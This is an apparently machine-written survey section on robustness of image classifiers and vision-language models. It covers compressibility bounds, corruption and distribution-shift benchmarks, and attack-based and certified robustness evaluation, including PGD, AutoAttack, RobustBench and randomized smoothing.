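The result closest to a proof that resource-constrained robustness conflicts with another notion of robustness is about networks that are easy to compress. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies two structures that make a network compressible. In one, a few neurons in each layer have much larger weights than the rest, so engineers can prune the others. In the other, a few directions account for most of what a layer does, so engineers can store a smaller approximation of the layer.

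The second kind is easiest to explain with singular values. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, which stretches some directions more than others. The singular values are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest is the spectral norm, $\|W\|_2$, which is the most the layer can stretch any input. The square root of the sum of their squares is the Frobenius norm, $\|W\|_F$, which measures the overall size of the matrix's entries.

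A 100-by-100 matrix whose singular values are all 1 has the same Frobenius norm, 10, as one with four singular values of 5 and 96 of zero. Engineers can store the second matrix as two thin matrices with 800 numbers in total, instead of 10,000. But it magnifies a change to the input fivefold if the change lies along one of the four strong directions, while the first matrix leaves the length of any change the same. Random noise comes out of both matrices with the same mean squared length, because that depends only on the Frobenius norm. A test with random noise could therefore miss the difference that an attacker would exploit.

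Barsbey and colleagues generalize this to matrices in which the smaller singular values are not exactly zero. If the $k$ largest of $h$ singular values make up all but a share $\varepsilon$ of their sum, and the $k$-th is $(1-\beta)$ times the largest, then

$$\|W\|_2\le\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\,\|W\|_F.$$

The bound rises as $k$ gets smaller or $\beta$ gets larger, where a larger $\beta$ means the dominant values are more unequal. For the two example matrices, the bounds are 1 and 25, and the true values are 1 and 5. The bound rises with the true value but can be far too high. A corresponding bound for dominant neurons applies to $L_\infty$ attacks.

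The magnifications multiply across layers. Three layers that each magnify by 5 could turn an alteration of size 0.01 into one of 1.25, but only if the output of each layer lines up with the strong directions of the next. Barsbey and colleagues include a correction for imperfect alignment. For two classes, they show that the loss under attack is at most the ordinary loss plus the product of the attacker's budget, the magnification limit and the size of the final layer's weights.

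An upper bound on the loss can't prove that a compressible network is vulnerable, since the true loss may be far below it. Barsbey and colleagues also derive lower bounds on the norms of individual layers, with similar implications, but a layer can magnify its input strongly without causing a wrong answer. The evidence that the upper bound is a useful predictor comes from experiments. In a small network whose compressibility they varied, the bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured gap between ordinary and adversarial loss.

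The theorem concerns compressible networks, not the act of compression. Deleting the 96 empty directions from the second example matrix does not change its behaviour. The matrix was already vulnerable because training had concentrated the weight. The comparison also holds the total weight constant. Without that constraint, a matrix with four singular values of 1 and the rest zero takes just as little storage and magnifies nothing. Small models without sensitive directions are therefore possible in principle. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, by Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, presents a related training method that limits the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values in the compressed part of each layer. The paper reports less sensitivity to attack without a loss of clean accuracy.

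The theorem covers pruning and low-rank approximation but not quantization, which Barsbey and colleagues leave to future research. They suggest combining moderate pruning with quantization or distillation.

### The number of parameters and the cost of learning

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) relates robustness to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Suppose a model with $P$ parameters fits $n$ training examples of $d$ dimensions with an error below the noise level in their labels. Under certain conditions on the inputs and the parameters, its Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which its output can change with its input, must be at least of the order of $\sqrt{nd/P}$. A smooth fit therefore needs about $nd$ parameters, whereas $n$ can be enough to fit the data at all. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, $nd$ is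 about 154 million, and a model with a hundredth as many parameters has a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant about ten times as high.

The theorem provides only limited evidence against small models. It applies only to models that fit the noise in their training labels, which a small model may not do. It also concerns the model's steepest point, which may be far from the inputs that a deployed model receives. Images probably vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, which would make the relevant $d$ smaller. Engineers can't use the theorem to work out how many weights they can safely prune from a trained network.

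A robust classifier may also exist but be too hard to find. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, constructed a classification problem where this happens. As Yang and colleagues summarize it, finding a classifier that is both robust and accurate takes far more computation than finding one that is merely accurate. The existence proof for separated classes therefore leaves open whether any practical algorithm can learn the classifier. Because the constructed problem is artificial, the result doesn't show that image classification is hard in this way. It also concerns only computation during training, so it gives no reason to think that a robust classifier would need a lot of computation to run.

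## Tests with corrupted images and newly collected data

Researchers can also study robustness empirically, by running models on images that differ from their training data and counting the errors. They either alter existing test images with software or collect new ones. Altering images takes less effort, and the tester knows exactly what changed. Newly collected images are closer to the images a deployed model receives, but it is often unclear how they differ from the old ones.

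### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled web photographs in 1,000 classes, and for most of the 2010s it was the standard test for image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression) to ImageNet's test images. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of every image. They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test would then no longer measure how well a network handles images that differ from its training data.

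Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If $e_f(c,s)$ is the error rate of a network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $e_A(c,s)$ is AlexNet's, the network's corruption error is

$$\frac{e_f(c,1)+e_f(c,2)+\dots+e_f(c,5)}{e_A(c,1)+e_A(c,2)+\dots+e_A(c,5)}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. The fog error rates below are invented.

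| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60% | 65% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 360 |
| Newer network | 35% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 260 |

The newer network's corruption error is 260/360, or 72%. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error on clean images. Suppose these errors are 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for the newer network, the published figures for AlexNet and ResNet-50. The relative corruption error is then $(260-119.5)/(360-217.5)$, or 99%. The newer network makes 28% fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but fog adds almost as many mistakes to the newer network's total as to AlexNet's.

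The real scores from 2019 followed this pattern. ResNet-50's corruption errors ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for glass blur, with a mean of 76.7%. Its clean error was only 55% of AlexNet's, so much of its advantage disappeared on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that relative robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet. SqueezeNet, a small network, had a slightly lower clean error than AlexNet but a worse mCE, at 104.4%, largely because it made 34% more errors on JPEG-compressed images.

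ImageNet-C can only contain changes that someone knows how to program. Each corrupted picture keeps the subject, angle and background of the original photo. Real fog comes with headlights, wet roads and fewer pedestrians, but the fog algorithm adds none of these.

### A second ImageNet test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to collect new images from the same distribution as ImageNet. They took candidates from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet had used, limited them to a similar upload period, and paid online workers to check the labels using the original instructions. Accuracy on the resulting 10,000 images, called ImageNetV2, was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set. The best model of the time fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

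Chance variation in a sample of 10,000 images explains a drop of about one point. Researchers had also tuned models on the old test set for years, which could have inflated their scores without making the models better. If this had caused the drop, the newest models should have gained little on the new images, but each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

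In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the difficulty to matching images by selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that an image shows a given class. Frequencies estimated from only a few workers per image are noisy, so selecting images this way lets in some whose true frequency is lower than measured. After the researchers remeasured the frequencies and corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

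ImageNetV2 is therefore weaker evidence that classifiers are brittle than it first seemed, but it is good evidence that test scores depend on details of how the data are cleaned. Recht and colleagues had already found that they could restore the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues also found that a model's old score predicts its new one. In percentages, their fitted line for ImageNet is

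$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}-20.2.$$

It can't hold everywhere, since it predicts a negative accuracy for any model below about 18%. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, got better fits by first stretching both axes with the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)+b.$$

In Recht and colleagues' data, a line through the scores of AlexNet (56.5% on the original images, 44.0% on the new ones) and the best model predicts an older kind of classifier's new score more accurately on the stretched scale than in plain percentages. That classifier scored 35.1% on the original images and 24.1% on the new ones. The line predicts a new score of 25.3% on the stretched scale and 18.8% in plain percentages.

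Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and compared their accuracy on original and shifted test sets. For ImageNetV2 and several new versions of CIFAR-10, a line relating the two accuracies explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data. Training for longer, changing the settings or adding more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

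They also used three datasets from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks based on distribution shifts that occur in applications. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of variation that the line explains.

| WILDS dataset | Task | What is new in the shifted test | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Classify satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.98 |
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a camera-trap photograph | Cameras in other places | 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet, 0.54 for others |
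| Camelyon17 | Find tumour tissue in a microscope image | A different hospital | No reliable line |

Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. A buyer who saw only the first accuracy figure could not have told which models would work at the new hospital.

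Higher clean accuracy sometimes goes with lower accuracy on shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (ID means in-distribution and OOD means out-of-distribution). They retrained the last layer of ten Camelyon17 networks many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, more training slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals but lowered it on the new one. The pattern was clearer in a second set of models, which they had trained to rely on different features from one another. They also found inverse relations, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets.

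Earlier studies could easily have missed this inverse relation. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the downward slopes merged into a vertical streak. They attribute the relation to reliance on spurious features. In the Waterbirds collection of bird photographs, for example, the background usually matches the species in the training data, but less often in the shifted test data.

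Wrong labels can have a similar effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise in the training data can be enough to reverse the correlation when combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the answer. They prove a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers on shifted data under these conditions.

The linear relation therefore holds for many shifts, with known exceptions. Choosing the model with the best clean accuracy is sensible when the relation holds but harmful when it is inverse. Finding out which case applies requires at least some labelled data from the new setting.

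### Effective robustness and the testbed of 204 models

If most models lie on a line, a model that lies above it is unusual. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is clean accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is shifted accuracy, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. They fit the line to standard models, meaning those trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness.

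With Recht and colleagues' line as $\beta$, an invented model with 80% clean accuracy is predicted to score $1.11\times80-20.2=68.6\%$ on ImageNetV2. If it scores exactly that, its effective robustness is zero. A developer then applies a method meant to make the model more robust, and its clean accuracy falls to 75%. The line now predicts 63.1% on ImageNetV2, but the model scores 66%. Its effective robustness has risen to 2.9 points, even though it classifies fewer shifted images correctly than before. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy itself, which here is $66-68.6=-2.6$ points. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

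"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tests 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Seven of these conditions are natural shifts, which use unmodified images. They include ImageNetV2, video frames, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes. Most of the other conditions are synthetic changes to images, such as corruptions and adversarial attacks.

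Gains in robustness to synthetic changes rarely carried over to natural ones. Among models with a robustness method or extra training data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness on attacks. ImageNetV2 has problems, but comparisons with the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions. Adversarially trained models did gain effective robustness on small changes between video frames, though their overall accuracy there usually fell.

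Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and blur, predicted performance on new datasets better than the average over all corruptions. But models trained on brightness changes or blur improved little on those datasets, so developers can't rely on the correlation to choose training corruptions. There were exceptions, such as a combination of two methods that alter training images, which gained 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, a dataset of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

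Only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to several natural shifts, and it did not do so reliably. One network trained partly on 300 million Google images had a drop of 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.2. Training on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's images per class lowered accuracy but left models on the line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift, so the number of images can't be the whole explanation.

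The testbed also contains ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it. For stronger models, each extra percentage point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A test built from one model's errors is very hard for that model and earlier ones, but later models may improve on it quickly.

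### Models trained on web-scale data

These results come from 2020, when most image classifiers were trained on ImageNet. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. To classify a photograph, it compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP lies well above the line for ImageNet-trained models on several natural shifts, and later work treats this as a known strength.

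The main objection to using effective robustness to evaluate CLIP is that a shift for an ImageNet model may not be a shift for CLIP. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, but CLIP's 400 million training images from the web also include sketches, paintings and objects in odd places, as do many of the shifted test sets. Effective robustness compares CLIP with models that were not trained on such images, so it counts the benefit of CLIP's training data as robustness.

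This objection has two versions. If near copies of the test images were in the training data, CLIP's test scores would be inflated and would be a poor guide to its performance on new images of the same kind. If the training data merely contained other sketches, the scores would fairly estimate how well CLIP handles sketches, but not how well it would handle a kind of image that is rare on the web. The second version matters less to someone who wants to classify sketches than to someone who wants to inspect machine parts. One can test it by removing similar images from the training data, retraining the model and comparing the results.

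Outsiders often can't do that because many developers disclose little about their training data, as Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*. The horizontal axis is also a problem, because ImageNet accuracy measures performance on familiar data for a model trained on ImageNet, whereas ImageNet is itself a new dataset for CLIP. CLIP's distance from the line therefore mixes the effects of two shifts.

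### Corruption tests for vision-language models

Many newer models take an image and a question as input and answer in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models with open weights, the largest with 30 billion parameters. It used 42 alterations at three severities each and 7 on-or-off changes, such as flipping the image, for 133 altered settings in total. The questions came from the existing benchmarks MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from academic subjects.

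How bad an image looks to a person was a poor predictor of how much the models' scores fell. On MMBench, mild glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally, lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered them by 1.6. The worst alteration for each model, typically an extreme resizing, lowered its score by between 26 and 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models' image encoders, which cut a picture into small patches, perform poorly when an alteration disturbs the structure within patches.

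Turning the image upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowered it by 10.1. Some of this drop may not be a failure of the models, because the testers kept the original questions and answers. The right answer to a question about what is above the table changes when the picture is upside down, and inverting the colours makes a red car cyan.

Saxena and colleagues also checked how much the models used the images. Removing the image lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. On MMMU-Pro, one small model averaged about half a point higher with altered images than with clean ones. It looks robust mainly because it made little use of the images. They also report an mCE, but they replace AlexNet with a different reference model for each set of questions. The best mCE on MMBench, 62.9%, therefore can't be compared with ResNet-50's 76.7%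 on ImageNet-C.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested how 22 models handle changes in what an image contains. They ran the models on ImageNet-A, on pictures with misleading words, such as a cat with a "dog" label, and on generated pictures of animals in unusual scenes. Google's SigLIP2 models were the most robust overall. Text in the image often misled CLIP. Versions of CLIP with extra adversarial training often did worse than the standard ones, which fits the earlier finding that robustness to attack doesn't readily carry over.

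The conditions that the audit calls "natural adversarial" fall between natural and adversarial robustness because the images look natural, but people selected or made them to cause errors. For the animal pictures, the researchers used a search algorithm to find descriptions that produced images a classifier mislabeled more than 84% of the time. Low accuracy on such images shows that a weakness exists, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it.

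### Shifts that no test set contains

Taori and colleagues acknowledge that their natural shifts are a small share of those that could occur, so a model could perform well on all of them and still fail on another. For instance, they did not test how well models work for different demographic groups. A benchmark can include a shift only if someone thought of it and could obtain and label the images. Rare conditions and ones that arise after a model's release are the least likely to be included.

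Koddenbrock and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by matching the test to the setting where a model is used. They gave the language model GPT-4o a description of each setting and had it select suitable corruptions from a list. It selected artificial clouds for satellite images and grid distortion for factory inspection. Across six settings, CLIP was on average the most robust of three models, though one of the others did relatively better in some settings. The selection is still limited to the corruptions on the list.

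Their framework doesn't need labelled images, which helps where labels are expensive. It can instead count how often a corruption changes a model's answer. Like Tibo and colleagues' definition of robustness, though, this count doesn't measure whether the answers are correct.

All the tests so far also assume that the right answer is among the options. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) distinguish covariate shift, where familiar classes look different, from semantic shift, which includes cases where new classes appear. If a classifier trained on cats and dogs receives a picture of a fox, both of its possible answers are wrong. It should reject the image, but accuracy on a fixed list of classes doesn't measure whether it would.

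### Consistency on easy questions

By late 2026 the strongest models answered most easy questions correctly, so it became more useful to ask how consistently they did so. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Those within a family need the same skill but differ in details like names, layout or colours.

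Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If $c$ of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all right is $\binom{c}{4}/\binom{6}{4}$. A family's score is the product of these chances over its four questions, which is the chance that all 16 drawn answers are right. Even one wrong answer lowers the score from 100% to 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible draws for that question leave it out.

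The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average family score was 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, at 92.4%. Small differences between models on a single try became large ones on family scores. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on family score.

Part of this is arithmetic, since a model that is right 96.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 59% of the time. GPT-6 Astra has that single-try accuracy but a family score of 83.4%, so its errors must cluster. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right on only some tries. Distribution shift didn't cause the second half, since the input was identical each time.

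The variants do show that models are sensitive to small changes in the input. Among the 12 best models, most families with any errors had them on only one of the four variants, and different models often failed on the same one. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with a single variant but made few errors on the other three. Visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging positions, made up 73% of wrong answers.

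Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. The selection is milder than ImageNet-A's, because one failure in several tries was enough, and 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished. There is also no equivalent score for people, because each volunteer answered only once and saw none of the variants. Individual volunteers, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right. If their errors were independent, a person that accurate would get all four questions in a family right about 68% of the time.

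## Tests by attack and by mathematical guarantee

A tester measures clean accuracy by running the model once on each test image. Robust accuracy depends on every permitted alteration of each image, and there are far too many to try. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 brightness levels allows up to 17 values for each, or about $10^{3780}$ versions of one image. Testers therefore either search for a version that the model gets wrong or try to prove that none exists.

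An attack that succeeds on an image shows that the model is not robust there, but one that fails may only have searched poorly. A proof that no attack can succeed on the image also settles the question, while failing to find a proof leaves it open. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a critic can refute a defence with one working attack, whereas the defender must show that no attack works.

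### Both bounds on the same 1,000 inputs

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 images correctly. An attack finds harmful alterations for 350 of these, so at most 550 are robust. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs of robustness, certifies 480 of the 550. Robust accuracy is therefore between 48% and 55%, with 70 images undecided. A stronger attack and a slower, more thorough verifier can narrow the range. All figures in the table are invented.

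| | Wrong from the start or under attack | Undecided | Certified | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack and verifier | 450 | 70 | 480 | 48% to 55% |
| Stronger attack, slower verifier | 480 | 15 | 505 | 50.5% to 52% |

When a model is tested with several attacks, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If the model classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly under one attack and 620 under another, but only 550 under both, the upper bound on its robust accuracy is 55%. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting this figure instead of the result of the single best attack.

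RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists upper and lower bounds on the robust accuracy of one five-layer CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, and proofs guarantee 32.24%, which leaves only 40 of the 10,000 test images undecided. The network's robustness is therefore known precisely, but its accuracy on clean images is only 44.73%.

### Projected gradient descent

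The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used both to test networks and to train them. Whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, PGD keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss would change with each number in the input, and adjusts the input to increase it:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y))\big).$$

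Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each input number. For an $L_\infty$ budget, the attack uses only the sign of each slope and moves every number by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any number outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

If a pixel has an original brightness of 120 and the attack has a budget of 8 and a step of 2, the pixel must stay between 112 and 128. PGD starts from a random permitted value, such as 125. If a brighter pixel would increase the loss, the next value is 127. If that is still true at 127, the step leads to 129, and the projection reduces it to 128. Once the other pixels have changed too, a darker pixel may increase the loss, and the value then goes back to 126. All 3,072 numbers are updated this way at every step. After a set number of steps, the tester checks the model's answer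 and may start again from another random point.

PGD can miss the worst input because the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The peaks they found were far apart but very similar in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients. This has held up fairly well for their own networks. They reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and RobustBench, which uses stronger attacks, lists their network at 44.04%.

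### Gradient masking

PGD fails to find harmful alterations if the slopes are useless, even when such alterations exist close to the original input. Researchers call this gradient masking. A defence can cause it by using a computation with no usable slope, by adding randomness that changes the slope each time it is calculated, or by passing the input through so many successive computations that the slopes shrink towards zero or become extremely large.

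Thermometer encoding, one of the defences Athalye and colleagues examined, is an example of the first kind. It replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so a ten-digit code turns 0.66 into 1111110000. A slightly brighter pixel usually has the same code, so the slope is zero except where the code jumps. The defence's designers had to build a special attack for it, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by about 8 levels. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by running the network unchanged but computing the slopes as though the code rose smoothly.

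The designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The better attack reduced this to 30%, whereas Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% in the same study. The encoded network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training.

Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers had thought it computationally impossible to attack the full range of random choices. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging gradients over random draws, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.

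"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. These defences were said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

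Gradient masking often leaves traces in a defence's own test results. An attack that may change an image without limit should always succeed, since it can replace the image altogether, and if it fails, the attack is broken. An attacker who knows the model's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, and an attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. In its original evaluation, thermometer encoding failed the check on knowledge of the weights. Images altered to fool a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access reduced it only to 80%.

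### AutoAttack

PGD can overestimate a network's robustness even when the network has no such defence, if the tester chooses the wrong settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified the fixed step size and the usual loss as two causes.

Their version of PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps increased the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising. After each halving, it restarts from the input that gave the highest loss.

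The problem with the loss comes from rounding. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of the answers, but the top probability becomes so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. The computed slope of the usual loss is then zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein's alternative loss uses ratios of scores:

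$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the right class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the right class has a score of 10 and the next two have 6 and 2, the loss is $-4/8=-0.5$. It is still $-0.5$ after multiplying all three by 1,000.

Changing the loss strengthened the attack more than changing the step rule. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best PGD setting with the usual loss. The new step rule alone reduced this to 54.00%, and combining it with the new loss reduced it to 48.53%.

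AutoAttack combines two versions of the improved PGD with two older attacks and requires no tuning. One of the older attacks looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the other uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. Croce and Hein ran the combination on more than 50 published models, and a version that used slightly more computation gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case. For 13 models the difference was over 10 percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

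### Adaptive attacks and the RobustBench leaderboard

An adaptive attack is tailored to the defence it targets. By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence included an attempt at an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen such defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Their attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers, which had often reused attacks that beat earlier defences without adjusting them to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

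RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model it lists. Its maintainers accept that adaptive evaluation is useful, but argue that it takes a lot of time and that testers can mostly estimate robustness without it if they restrict which models they consider. The project restricts defences that use randomness or run an optimization loop on each input, since these often only obstruct gradient attacks. When an outside attack beats AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows the lower figure as the model's best known robust accuracy and uses it to rank the model.

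The leaderboard itself offers evidence on this disagreement. For most ordinary adversarially trained networks, the AutoAttack figure and the best known figure are equal or differ by less than a tenth of a point. They differ more for networks with unusual components. One that includes a differential equation solver has 71.28% under AutoAttack and 64.20% under an attack borrowed from a related network. MeanSparse, an operator that removes small variations in the internal features of a finished network, is a more delicate case:

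| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three rows, from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards, robustness appears to improve under AutoAttack alone but falls slightly under the adapted attack. A standard test seems good enough for standard networks, but anyone who adds a new component still needs to test it with an attack designed for that component.

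In April 2026 the WideResNet-94-16 without MeanSparse, which its developers trained with 300 million synthetic images, ranked first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the $L_\infty$ budget of 8 levels. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first in June. Its robust accuracy is far above Mądry and colleagues' 44%, but an attacker can still change the right answer to a wrong one on about a fifth of the images. Four defences near the bottom of the leaderboard have robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%, little or no better than the ordinary network listed below them.

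Progress on the board has slowed or moved elsewhere, and its newest model dates from 2024 (Bunzel, 2026). Bunzel's *VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on four boards with that of ordinary networks. Where he found a figure for exactly the same architecture, the average loss was between 4.0 and 14.0 percentage points, depending on the board. The first entry's clean accuracy of 93.68% is only 1.1 points below that of the leaderboard's own ordinary network, at 94.78%, but the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel lists reaches 99.5%. His comparison also ranks models by AutoAttack alone, which puts MeanSparse first on every board.

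### Randomized smoothing

Proofs of robustness avoid the cycle of new attacks defeating new defences. The method that works with the largest networks is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight robustness guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method makes a new classifier from an existing one by adding different Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, running the original network on each, and returning the most common answer.

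Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability that the network gives the winning class on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then no alteration with an $L_2$ length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the outcome of the vote. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the radius is $0.25\times(2.33+2.33)$, or about 1.16.

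The proof is easiest with two classes. An attacker who moves the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The worst case for the defender is that all the wrong answers lie behind a flat boundary, straight ahead in the direction of the move. After a move of length $\|\delta\|$, the winning class still has a probability of at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big),$$

which is above one half as long as $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example, a move of length 1 could reduce the winner's share from 99% to 63%, and it would still win. This is the same distance as in Ford and colleagues' formula for linear classifiers, but here it is a guarantee for any network, because it concerns the vote and makes no assumption about the network underneath.

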